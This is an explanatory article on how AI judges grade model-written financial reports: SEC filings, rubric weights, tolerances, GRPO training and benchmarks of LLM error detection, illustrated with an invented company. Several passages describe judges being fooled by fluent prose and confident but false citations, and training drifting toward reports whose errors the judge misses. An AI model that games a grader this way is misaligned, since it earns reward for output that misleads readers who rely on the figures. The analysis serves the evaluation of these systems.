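# Checking figures, calculations and filing citations when AI judges grade financial reports

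## How a financial report is turned into a score

An AI-written financial report is a document, such as an earnings summary or a valuation, that a large language model writes from a company's published accounts. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so a second language model often grades the report by going through a list of criteria and deciding which ones the report meets. The grade can be used to compare models, or to train the model that wrote the report to produce more of whatever earned a high grade.

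Financial reports are awkward to score this way because so much of their value depends on figures that are either right or wrong. A reader who acts on a valuation needs the revenue, the arithmetic and the source to be correct, and good writing doesn't make up for an error in any of them.

### The documents behind the figures

Most of the figures in a report on a US public company should trace back to documents the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The main one is the annual report, called the 10-K. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, it covers the business, its risks and management's account of the year, and it contains the audited financial statements: income statement, balance sheets, cash flows and stockholders' equity, with explanatory notes. Companies also file a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the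 first three quarters. No 10-Q covers the fourth quarter, so anyone who wants fourth-quarter revenue has to find it elsewhere or subtract the first nine months' revenue from the full-year figure. This schedule may change, since the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies file twice-yearly reports instead of 10-Qs. It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented criticism of it from a group of Wharton professors.

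The company's chief executive and chief financial officer, not the SEC, certify the accuracy of these filings. For grading, a figure is therefore "correct" if it agrees with the filing, so a report that faithfully copies a misstated filing will pass.

Many companies first publish their figures in an earnings release, a press release attached to an 8-K, the SEC form for current events. According to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, the release typically summarizes financial statements that later appear in full in the 10-Q or 10-K. One year's revenue can therefore appear in the earnings release, that year's 10-K, and the comparison column of the next year's 10-K. A citation has to identify one of these documents, and that document has to contain the figure.

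XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a set of machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings. According to the SEC's *Inline XBRL*, the tags link each value to a definition and a reporting period. A program can then look up revenue for fiscal 2025 without interpreting the layout of a table. The SEC adopted the XBRL requirement for operating companies in 2009, and in 2018 it moved them to Inline XBRL, which produces a single document that both people and machines can read. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites studies in which language models made fewer errors when they worked from structured data than from HTML or unstructured text.

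The tagging requirement covers the financial statements in 10-Ks and 10-Qs, including footnotes. In an 8-K, it covers only the cover page and certain revised statements, according to the SEC. The figures in an earnings release therefore normally have no tags, and code that checks them must read the text or wait for the 10-Q or 10-K. Tagged data also has gaps.

### One company and three faulty reports

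The examples from here on use an invented company, Larkmoor Pumps. Its revenue grew 20%, from $1,000m in 2024 to $1,200m in 2025. Its operating income in 2025 was $180m, after $60m of depreciation and amortization. Depreciation and amortization are accounting charges that spread the cost of equipment and other long-lived assets over the years they are used, and the company pays no cash when it records them.

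An analyst who wants to value Larkmoor might start from EBITDA, which stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, and multiply it by a number based on what comparable companies sell for. Suppose that number is 10, that Larkmoor's net debt (debt minus cash) is $400m and that it has 100m shares:

- EBITDA = $180m + $60m = $240m
- Enterprise value = 10 × $240m = $2,400m
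- Equity value = $2,400m − $400m = $2,000m
- Value per share = $2,000m ÷ 100m = $20

The third line subtracts net debt because lenders have a claim on enterprise value. The CFA Institute's *Market-Based Valuation* (2025) defines enterprise value as the market value of a company's debt and equity minus its cash and investments. It also describes EBITDA, which is calculated before interest, as a flow to all providers of capital. Ten times EBITDA is therefore a value for the whole business, and shareholders own what remains after net debt is subtracted.

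The first line assumes that EBITDA equals operating income plus depreciation and amortization. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) defines the "earnings" in EBITDA as net income, so EBITDA includes items that operating income leaves out. The first line gives the right answer for Larkmoor only because the company has no such items. If it had also made a $10m gain on selling an investment, recorded below operating income, EBITDA would be $250m and the same valuation method would give $21 a share. Even a simple valuation can therefore have two defensible answers if the definition of EBITDA isn't specified.

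Now take three reports on Larkmoor, each sound except for one fault.

The first gives the correct revenue for both years but the wrong growth rate, 16.7%. Its author divided the $200m increase by 2025 revenue instead of 2024 revenue.

The second adds net debt instead of subtracting it. This gives an equity value of $2,800m, or $28 a share, which is 40% too high. If the shares trade at $22, the error makes an overpriced stock look cheap.

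The third correctly states 2025 revenue as $1,200m but cites the 10-K for 2024, which shows $1,000m and which Larkmoor filed before it had full-year results for 2025. This is a misattributed figure, meaning a number that exists in some source but that the report credits to the wrong company, period, line item or document.

### Criteria, weights and a judge

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading a report, usually one that experts wrote or approved. A criterion is a single requirement, such as "computes revenue growth correctly", and its weight reflects how much it matters. The judge is the language model that decides whether the report meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the resulting score as

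score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of each and c is 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In words, it is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of all the weights. The division keeps the score between 0 and 1, provided the weights are positive, and makes scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form as a weighted sum without the division.

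Gunjal and colleagues worked in medicine and science, not finance, and had language models write their rubrics from reference answers. They set the weights by label: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. A fourth label, at 0.9, covers pitfalls, which they worded positively so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. With the first three labels, a small rubric for Larkmoor could look like this:

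| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States 2025 revenue | 1.0 |
| Derives a value per share correctly | 1.0 |
| Computes revenue growth correctly | 0.7 |
| Cites the right filing for each figure | 0.7 |
| Discusses the main risks | 0.7 |
| Opens with a clear summary | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 4.4. A report that fails only the growth criterion earns 3.7 of that total, so it scores 3.7 ÷ 4.4, or 0.84. The three faulty reports score as follows, depending on whether the judge notices the fault.

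| Report | Value per share | Score if the judge catches the fault | Score if the judge misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from the wrong base year | $20 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Net debt added | $28 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Revenue cited to the wrong filing | $20 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Even a vigilant judge gives the $28 report 0.77, the same score as a report with a flawless valuation that omits the risks and the summary. Weighted sums allow such ties, and different weights would only change where they occur.

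The judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall rating from 1 to 10, rather than a score for each criterion to be added up. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, this version gave the strongest results overall. They found fixed weights harder to tune, though easier to interpret. Separate criteria are practical for reports full of figures because code can check a single criterion, such as the growth rate, while the judge scores the rest.

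Rubrics seem to help judges. Gunjal and colleagues took prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, and paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. But choosing the better of two medical answers is a different task from finding one wrong percentage in a single financial report, with no correct version to compare it with.

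### What fluent writing can hide

How easily a reader can spot the three faults depends on what else the report shows. "Revenue rose 16.7% to $1,200m" reads well, and a reader can find the mistake from the report alone only if it also gives revenue for 2024. Similarly, a careful reader can spot the wrong sign in the share value calculation if the report sets out enterprise value, net debt and equity line by line, but not if it gives only the $28, which is not an absurd price.

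The wrong citation is the hardest of the three errors to detect in a fluent report. The revenue figure is correct, every calculation that uses it works, and the attached source makes the sentence look better supported. Rereading the report won't reveal the error, because the evidence is in another document. However, it may do the least damage of the three to a reader who never opens the source.

In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) list ways that AI judges go wrong, drawing on their experience validating language-model applications in financial institutions. Judges mistake fluency for correctness, and they give higher scores to reports with confident references even when the citations are invented. Averages can also hide a critical failure, as happened with the $28 report above. Payzun and colleagues give no error rates, so their list doesn't show how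 often each failure occurs. One of their remedies is to combine the judge's score with separate checks of the facts.

Code could do some of that checking. A programmatic check (a test run by a program) can recompute growth from the tagged revenue for 2024 and 2025, or redo the valuation if it has the inputs and the agreed formula. To check the citation, it would have to identify the filing the report names and look for the figure there. The report's fluency doesn't affect the result, but the program tests only what its author thought to specify.

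### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for producing outputs. When the reward is a judge's rubric score, training makes the policy more likely to write the kinds of reports that the judge scores highly, whether or not the judge has assessed them correctly.

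A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Of the nineteen methods Shan and Shao tabulate, eight train with GRPO and a ninth uses an extension of it. GRPO samples several reports for the same prompt, scores each one and averages the scores. It then makes reports that scored above the average more likely, depending on how far above it they scored, and reports that scored below it less likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

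Suppose the group for Larkmoor contains a faultless report and the three faulty ones. The judge catches the wrong growth rate and the wrong sign but misses the wrong citation, so the scores are 1.00, 0.84, 0.77 and 1.00, with an average of about 0.90. Training pushes the policy away from the two reports with bad arithmetic and equally towards the faultless report and the one with the false citation, because both beat the average by about 0.10.

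GRPO learns only from score differences within the group. If all four reports received the same score, the policy would learn nothing from them, so a gate, a condition that removes or caps the rest of the reward when it fails, can leave GRPO without a signal. Missed errors can also skew training. If the reports with false citations happened to have better summaries, they would outscore those without, and the policy would drift towards them even though nobody intended to reward false citations. This raises the questions of which errors a judge can detect, which code can detect, and how training treats the errors that neither detects.

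## What makes a figure, a calculation or a citation wrong

Two of the three faulty reports on Larkmoor contain a wrong calculation, and the other contains a wrong citation. None contains a wrong figure, because every number they took from a filing was correct. Different checks catch different errors, so a grader should choose its check based on the kind of error it is looking for.

### Three kinds of error

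A figure here is a number that a report takes from a source. It is wrong if its value, unit, sign, period, company or definition doesn't match the source. For example, if a report gives Larkmoor's 2024 revenue as $1,200m, but Larkmoor filed that number for 2025, the figure is wrong.

A calculation is wrong if the result doesn't follow from the inputs, or if the method doesn't suit the question. The method for Larkmoor's 16.7% growth rate was wrong because it used the wrong base year, although the division was correct.

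A citation is wrong if the document it names doesn't support the figure. A misattributed figure is itself wrong if it comes from the wrong company, period or line item, but if a correct figure is credited to the wrong document, only the citation is wrong.

Each kind of error can occur without the others. Larkmoor's EBITDA of $240m is 20% of its revenue, and its revenue also grew by 20%, so a report that divided EBITDA by revenue and called the result revenue growth would print the right answer from the wrong formula. Real valuation workbooks can also be right by coincidence. A report that misread 2024 revenue as $1,100m but applied the right formula would calculate correctly from a wrong input and put growth at 9.1%. The report that cites the 2024 10-K for 2025 revenue has the correct figure but cites the wrong filing.

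A grader that checks only whether the final number is 20% would pass the answer that reached it by coincidence and fail the one that misread an input, without showing what went wrong in either. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions on SEC filings, the judge checks the inputs, the steps, the logic and the result.

One mistake can also make a report fail several criteria. If a report misstates 2025 revenue as $1,020m and cites the 2025 10-K, the citation strictly fails too, because the filing doesn't support that number. But the report cited the right document, and a reader who opens it will find the error. It seems fairer to count the mistake against the figure alone, and to fail the citation only if the document lacks the correct figure.

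Benchmarks differ in how seriously they treat a misattributed figure. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. The judge's instructions say that if an answer misreads a table and gives a number from the text the wrong label or year, it is an error but not a hallucination. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) is harsher, giving fabricated numbers 2 points out of 5 and figures attributed to the wrong company only 1.

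The choice affects how to read a headline result. A model that rarely invents numbers can still attach real ones to the wrong year. In Spörer's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.08%, but ranked thirteenth for accuracy, at 76.6%.

### Figures with more than one correct value

A figure is harder to check when its sources disagree. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) gives an example from Apple's cash flow statements. The 10-K for fiscal 2021 shows $880m from issuing stock in 2020 and −$126m of "other" financing flows. The next year's 10-K omits the stock line and shows "other" for 2020 as $754m, the sum of the two. Both versions were correct when Apple filed them. A criterion's expected value, which is the correct figure the grader fixes in advance along with its tolerance, therefore has to specify a filing as well as a period.

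Apple only moved money between lines, but a company can also revise a number because the old one was wrong. Suppose Larkmoor's 2025 10-K restates 2024 revenue as $980m. Revenue growth is now 22.4%, but a report that uses the $1,000m from the 2024 10-K will still get 20%. Both inputs match the cited filings and the division is correct, so checking each piece separately would miss that the growth rate conflicts with the company's latest accounts.

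Periods cause similar problems. Apple's fiscal 2020 ended on 26 September 2020, so "2020 revenue" could mean revenue for the fiscal year or the calendar year. *FINSEARCHCOMP* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 635 financial search questions, gave its question writers a guide to removing such ambiguities. Under the guide, "NVIDIA's revenue in 2024" becomes "for fiscal year 2024", and questions must name the currency, the unit and the accounting basis. A benchmark can do this because its questions can be rewritten before grading starts. In a free-form report, the model chooses the definition, and the grader has to work out which one it used.

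A figure's accounting basis is either GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules) or adjusted, which leaves out items that management or an analyst considers unusual. If Larkmoor's GAAP operating income is $180m after a $15m charge for closing a factory, its adjusted operating income without that charge is $195m. A report can correctly give either figure if it labels the basis correctly.

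Adjusted figures are hard to grade because the adjustments are partly a matter of opinion. In *FinanceQA*, Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025) asked four models for a company's adjusted EBITDA, and all four failed. They acknowledge that the analyst typically decides what to adjust, yet they graded by exact match with no partial credit. A model that made different but defensible adjustments would have scored zero, so the failures may partly reflect disagreement over what to adjust rather than poor analysis.

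A per-share value also depends on the share count. Basic shares are those that exist now, while diluted shares add those that stock options and similar instruments could create. If Larkmoor has $2,000m of equity, 100m basic shares and 104m diluted shares, its equity is worth $20.00 per basic share or $19.23 per diluted share.

Sometimes two formulas share a name. Payables days, calculated as payables ÷ cost of sales × 365, estimate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. Suppose Larkmoor's cost of sales is $730m and its payables rose from $80m to $100m during 2025. The year-end balance gives 50 days and the average balance gives 45. Mateega and colleagues treat only the average as correct, because it better represents the whole year. That is a good reason, but an analyst who wants the latest position might reasonably use the year-end balance. A rubric can specify one formula or accept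 both, but no sensible tolerance will cover a five-day gap.

A reference answer can rest on the wrong reading of an ambiguous question. Spörer describes a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021 that only two of the twenty models answered correctly. The reference lists five growth areas, including skin care and plant-based foods, but the text supplied to the models also contained Unilever's three formal reporting segments. Spörer thinks the models that failed confused the two. But someone who asks for a company's business segments could well want the formal ones, in which case the reference was wrong.

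A figure can appear in the source data and still be wrong because it answers a different question. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, using Indian mutual funds. They asked GPT-4.1 for a fund category's net inflow and supplied a record with a field called "growth", which held the month's change in assets. The model reported that number as the net inflow, overstating it by a factor of 2.9. A check that only looked for the number in the data would have passed the answer. When they used GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge and gave it the data, it identified 23 of 44 such mislabeled figures. With a dictionary explaining what each field measured, it identified 40.

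### Rounding and tolerances

A tolerance is how far a stated number may be from the expected value and still pass. Some tolerance is unavoidable because filings contain rounded numbers. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* explains that a reported 12 could stand for anything between 11.5 and 12.5.

Rounded parts don't always add up to a rounded total. If Larkmoor's three divisions have revenue of $400.4m, $400.4m and $399.4m, a table in millions will show 400, 400 and 399, which add up to 1,199, but the total of $1,200.2m will appear as 1,200. The older XBRL rule effectively required the printed numbers to add up exactly, so it flagged sound accounts as inconsistent. The newer rule, which XBRL International finalized in February 2023, checks whether the range of values that would round to the printed total overlaps the range implied by the parts.

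Rounding also affects ratios. Larkmoor's growth, calculated from revenue in whole millions, could be anywhere from 19.9% to 20.1%. The range is much wider for small numbers. If profit rises from $2m to $3m, growth is 50% on the printed figures, but the true growth could be anywhere from zero to 133%. A grader that requires "50.0%" there requires more precision than the filing contains.

Published graders use very different tolerances. Fin-RATE's instructions to its judge allow no rounding unless the question permits it. *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long-form financial answers, accepts anything within 1% of the reference. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (Ma, Lin and Parameswaran, 2026) uses a judge prompt that gives partial credit. A numerical answer earns up to 0.60 for accuracy, 0.25 for the right unit, 0.10 for being a single clear answer and 0.05 for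 containing no contradictions. An answer outside the rounding tolerance but within 1% gets half the accuracy credit, and an answer with the wrong unit gets no accuracy credit.

Suppose a question asks for Larkmoor's 2025 revenue in millions of dollars, and the filing gives $1,200m. Three answers would fare as follows.

| Grader | "$1,206m" | "$1.2bn" | "$1,800m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, rounding differences only | Fail | Pass | Fail |
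| *FinLFQA* | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Under Ma and colleagues' weights, a revenue figure that is 50% too high oddly scores higher than the correct amount given in billions. Their rule makes sense if the answer goes into a spreadsheet set up for millions, but a human reader would much rather have the correct $1.2bn.

Unit normalization, which converts amounts to a common scale before comparing them, avoids that result but can also accept wrong figures. FinLFQA correctly treats 3 million and 3,000 thousands as equal. It also applies scale factors such as 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000. If a program tries each factor on the bare numbers until one fits, it will match revenue of "$1.2m" to $1,200m and miss a thousandfold error. Hu and colleagues' judge accepts an answer with no unit, which is reasonable when the question names the unit but risky in a report.

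Signs need similar care. Apple's 10-K shows the cash it used for financing in 2020 as (86,820), with parentheses marking a negative number. A report that says Apple "used $86,820m" is correct without the minus sign, because "used" already conveys it. In *RiskReason* (2026), a benchmark of financial risk tasks, some answers failed strict grading over signs, scales and labels although their financial reasoning was sound.

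FinSearchComp sets its tolerance by the type of data. For the latest prices of major stocks and indices, Hu and colleagues allow only rounding differences and grade after the market has closed. For other regional indices, they accept any value between the day's high and low. For exchange rates, they widen that range by a buffer because data providers disagree. Historical questions have their own margins, such as ±0.1% on the S&P 500's largest monthly rise. In a sample they checked by hand, the judge's accuracy was about 92% on live data and between 95% and 100% on historical questions. Filed revenue is historical and doesn't change during the day, so it needs little more than a rounding allowance.

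For percentages, the tolerance must also be specified as absolute or relative. An absolute margin of 0.01 percentage points around 13.56% accepts 13.55% to 13.57%. A relative margin of 1% accepts roughly 13.42% to 13.70%.

A generous tolerance can accept a figure that uses the wrong definition. Microsoft's 2024 earnings per share, which Mateega and colleagues reproduce from its 10-K, were $11.86 basic and $11.80 diluted. The two differ by about 0.5%, so a 1% tolerance would accept either one. Yadav and colleagues came close to the same problem with two versions of one fund, which had returned 14.72% and 13.97% a year. The gap was 0.75 points, just over their tolerance of 0.74. They decided to judge which version an answer meant by its stated label instead of its value. Graders of financial reports could likewise check the definition and the number separately.

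Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the tolerance. Outside finance, *ChartAgent* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini's accuracy on questions about charts was 30% with a tolerance of 0.1% and 51% with a tolerance of 15%.

Widening the tolerance doesn't fix a wrong expected value. RiskReason includes a statistical task that none of its eleven model configurations passed, but the task's reference answer still needs independent replication. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports errors in some reference answers in MultiHiertt, a set of questions on financial reports. The researchers also had to repair the numerical grading. They dropped another 377 questions because they couldn't reliably determine whether answers were right even with the source documents, which left 8,495.

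### When a small error matters

Mateega and colleagues argue that investment work needs near-perfect accuracy because errors can lose large sums and senior staff rely on their analysts' numbers without recalculating them. They say output that is 80% accurate is of little use because someone must check every line, which often takes longer than doing the work from scratch. They give no timings, but a calculation supports the need for near-perfect accuracy. If a report has 40 figures and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is about 67%.

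Mateega and colleagues compare their accuracy threshold to a 5% materiality threshold, for which they cite the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). This confuses two measures, since their threshold concerns the share of figures that are right, while materiality concerns how far off one figure can be before it matters. In the bulletin, SEC staff accept 5% as a first step but write that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important, and even a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations.

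Companies don't treat 5% as a sharp line either. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson) examines correspondence between companies and the SEC. In most cases, managers had judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. Those managers stood to benefit from that conclusion, so their judgments are weak evidence of what investors would tolerate.

The effect of an error depends on what the report does with the number. Suppose a report values Larkmoor by its future cash flows instead of a multiple of EBITDA. In the simplest version, enterprise value equals next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the terminal growth rate. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require, and the terminal growth rate is the yearly rate at which cash flow grows forever. In this example, cash flow is $144m (12% of 2025 revenue),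 the discount rate is 9% and the terminal growth rate is 3%. Net debt is still $400m and there are 100m shares.

- No error: $144m ÷ 6% = $2,400m, or $20.00 a share
- Revenue 0.5% too high: $144.72m ÷ 6% = $2,412m, or $20.12 a share
- Growth rate 0.5 percentage points too high: $144m ÷ 5.5% = $2,618m, or $22.18 a share

With the shares trading at $22, the revenue error would not change a buyer's decision. The growth error shrinks the small difference that the formula divides by, which raises the value by 11% and makes an overpriced stock look slightly cheap. The distinction between percent and percentage points matters here too, because an error of 0.5% of the growth rate itself, from 3% to 3.015%, would add only six cents.

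The growth rate is also an estimate, and no filing contains its correct value. The SEC bulletin allows more imprecision in estimates than in items a company can measure precisely. Arguing for 3.5% in a report is therefore a judgment that an expert may dispute, but stating 3% and then calculating with 3.5% is an error.

The revenue error is not always harmless either. If analysts had expected $1,205m, a report that gives Larkmoor's revenue as $1,206m instead of the actual $1,200m would wrongly show that the company beat expectations.

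## Whether language models can find wrong numbers in financial statements

A reader can spot some wrong numbers without knowing the right ones, because a company's financial statements have to agree with one another. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income on the income statement must match net income on the cash flow statement. If Larkmoor's net income is $120m in one place and $126m in the other, at least one figure is wrong. A number that is wrong in the same way everywhere will pass these checks.

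A language model can attempt the same task, but it must determine from the numbers alone whether they are consistent, without the expected value that some judges are given.

### One changed number in a real filing

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, tried this with fifteen models. Panda took XBRL data from the 10-Ks of 43 S&P 500 companies, laid out each company's figures as a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, and confirmed that the basic accounting relationships held. These are the clean statements. To make a faulty version, Panda changed one number, up or down at random, by between 0.5% and 20%. The errors fall into four categories:

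- Arithmetic: the parts no longer add up to a subtotal or total (16 of the errors the models saw).
- Cross-statement: a number such as net income or closing cash no longer matches the same number in another statement (24 errors).
- Year-over-year: last year's closing balance no longer matches this year's opening balance, for example (15 errors).
- Magnitude: a visible number changes by a set percentage, to test how small an error a model can detect (7 errors).

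The full benchmark has 1,985 cases, but the models were tested on a much smaller sample. Panda dropped three cases in which the changed number didn't appear in the text given to the models. That left 105 cases, made up of the 43 clean statements and 62 with an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's run was excluded because too many calls failed, so there were fourteen complete runs.

Nine of the fourteen models raised false alarms on 95% to 100% of the clean statements. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, clean or faulty: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5, and DeepSeek V3.2. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms.

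### Why recall alone misleads

Recall is the share of faulty statements that a model flags. The seven models that flagged everything had perfect recall, but their flags tell a reader nothing, because a clean statement would have received one too. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag is worth:

likelihood ratio = share of faulty statements flagged ÷ share of clean statements flagged

The odds of an error after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If 100 of every 1,000 statements contain an error, the odds before a flag are 1 to 9. GPT-5.5 would flag all 1,000, with or without an error, so its ratio is 100% ÷ 100% = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9.

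Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, flagged 50% of the faulty statements and 20.9% of the clean ones, so it was 2.39 times as likely to flag a faulty statement as a clean one. At those rates, in a set of 100 faulty and 900 clean statements, it would flag 50 faulty ones and about 188 clean ones, so about 21% of its flags would be right.

| Run | Errors caught (of 62) | Clean statements flagged (of 43) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flag is right if 10% of statements have an error |
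|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven that flagged everything | 62 | 43 | 1.00 | 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 | 1.03 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 | 1.04 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 | 1.05 | 10% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 | 1.26 | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 | 1.29 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 | 2.39 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 | Undefined | 100% on these counts |

Gemma missed half the errors, yet a flag from it means more than a flag from any other model except Claude Sonnet 4.

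Common summary scores hide this. F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right), is 74.3% for the models that flagged everything but 60.8% for Gemma. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, describe the same problem in medicine. They tested fifteen models on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, with an error in one of the two. A model that flags every note gets an F1 of two-thirds without judging any pair correctly. Thirteen of the fifteen models judged fewer pairs correctly than random guessing would, though some had F1 scores that looked respectable.

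A model's passes can be informative even when its flags aren't. Qwen 3 235B passed 11 of the 43 clean statements but only 4 of the 62 faulty ones. In the example of 1,000 statements, a pass from Qwen would lower the chance of an error from 10% to about 3%, although that estimate depends on the four faulty statements it passed.

In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested their system on 1,000 cases from XBRL filings, all of them known violations of consistency rules. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than any in Panda's test, the system recognized 94.8% of the violations. A program that always answered "violation" would have recognized 100%. The test had no clean cases, so it can't measure false alarms on compliant filings, a limitation they acknowledge.

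### Missing lines and a misleading checklist

Panda went through the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms. In 39, the model's arithmetic was right and the numbers didn't add up, but the statements contained no error. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2bn and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0bn. The other $16.8bn was in prepaid expenses and similar items, which Panda's shortened statements leave out. For Amazon, the model subtracted tax from pre-tax income, got $60.9bn and rejected the reported net income of $77.7bn, which includes items that the shortened statement doesn't show.

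The prompt made this mistake easy to make. Its checklist includes questions such as "Does Cash + AR + Inventory = Total Current Assets?", where AR means accounts receivable. For a company like Cisco, the correct answer is no. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag only genuine errors, so the model has to work out for itself that a "no" may be harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for all 43 companies, which shows that the checklist doesn't make false alarms inevitable.

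Nobody knows how many of the false alarms the checklist caused. Panda wrote a second version of the prompt, warning that a subtotal may include lines that aren't shown, but didn't run it across the models. The only evidence from other prompts is for MiniMax M2.5, which still flagged every clean statement when Panda removed the checklist. A calculator probably wouldn't have helped, since the sums were already correct.

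Reports could easily cause the same problem because they quote selected lines. If a report on Larkmoor gives the total revenue of $1,200m but the revenue of only two of its three divisions, a judge that adds up the division figures will find them about $400m short of the total.

### What rounding does to the best result

The way Panda inserted the errors made them easier for Claude Sonnet 4 to find. Raising $532m by 0.5% gives $534.66m, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Some of the model's explanations cited these decimals. Panda therefore rounded the altered figures as they would be in a real filing and ran the test again. The model still raised no false alarms, but its recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, or 49 of the 62 errors. Qwen's recall fell from 93.5% to 83.9%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66.1%. Panda doesn't report results with rounded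 figures for the other eleven runs.

Some of the 13 errors that Claude Sonnet 4 missed may have been impossible to find. Panda treats an error as observable if the altered number is visible, even if no other visible number contradicts it. For example, if Cisco's inventory were 2% too high, the shortened balance sheet might contain nothing to prove it, because it already omits $16.8bn of current assets. A model could still catch the error if it had memorized the real filing during training, and Panda can't rule that out.

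The model's false alarm rate is also uncertain because the test included only 43 clean statements. The model raised no false alarms on them, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to 8.2%. At 8.2%, with recall of 79.0%, the likelihood ratio would be 9.6. In the example of 1,000 statements, the model would raise 79 correct flags and 74 false alarms, so about half its flags would be right. That result would still be far better than any other model's in the test.

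### What a fixed set of rules caught

For comparison, Panda wrote a program that checks fifteen accounting relationships. On the same 105 cases, with unrounded figures, it raised no false alarms and caught 32 of the 62 errors (51.6%). It caught all 24 cross-statement errors but only 2 of the 16 arithmetic errors. Claude Sonnet 4 caught more errors than the program, even when the figures were rounded.

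The program could not have raised false alarms on the clean data, because Panda chose relationships that hold exactly in that data. Where a company didn't report total liabilities, for example, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity, so the balance sheet was certain to balance. The program could raise false alarms on data from another source.

The program's recall depends on which relationships it checks and how much tolerance it allows. With a tolerance of 0.01%, it caught any error that broke one of its rules and missed the rest, so the size of an error made almost no difference. Across the full benchmark, it caught 52.8% of errors at that tolerance but 21.5% at 5%.

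Panda also tried thirty relationships instead of fifteen. Recall rose to 100%, but so did the false alarm rate. One of the added rules requires capital expenditure to equal all cash flow from investing, which fails if a company also buys another business. Like GPT-4.1, the code treated an incomplete list as complete, so this kind of false alarm isn't unique to language models.

### Errors in running text

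He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested models on 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. The documents include research reports, tender announcements and contracts, but not balance sheets or income statements. GPT-4o inserted fifteen types of error into the documents, and experts checked them. Each model then had to quote every faulty sentence and name the type of error.

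GPT-4o had the highest overall F1 of the models tested, though it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the errors. Its overall recall was 67% and its precision 38%, but it did much worse on numbers. It found 22% of the calculation errors, and only 6% of its flags for them were right. Where two parts of a document gave conflicting numbers, it found 60% of the errors with a precision of 9%. Two finance students reviewed 100 of the documents. On errors that required reasoning, including both of these types, about 85% of the students' flags were right, but they found only 44% of the errors.

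These results suggest many false alarms, but He and colleagues don't report how often models flagged a clean document, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Their scoring is also strict. GPT-4o flagged a waste plant's capacity given in "square meters per day", but got no credit because it labeled the mistake a format error instead of a unit error. It also wrongly flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a first-quarter report for 2025, possibly because its training data ended before then.

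Some flags that counted as wrong may have been right. In a separate set of 50 real documents, He and colleagues counted 187 errors. If the documents they used for the benchmark already contained errors that nobody had labeled, a model that found one would have lost precision.

### Complete tables with supporting transactions

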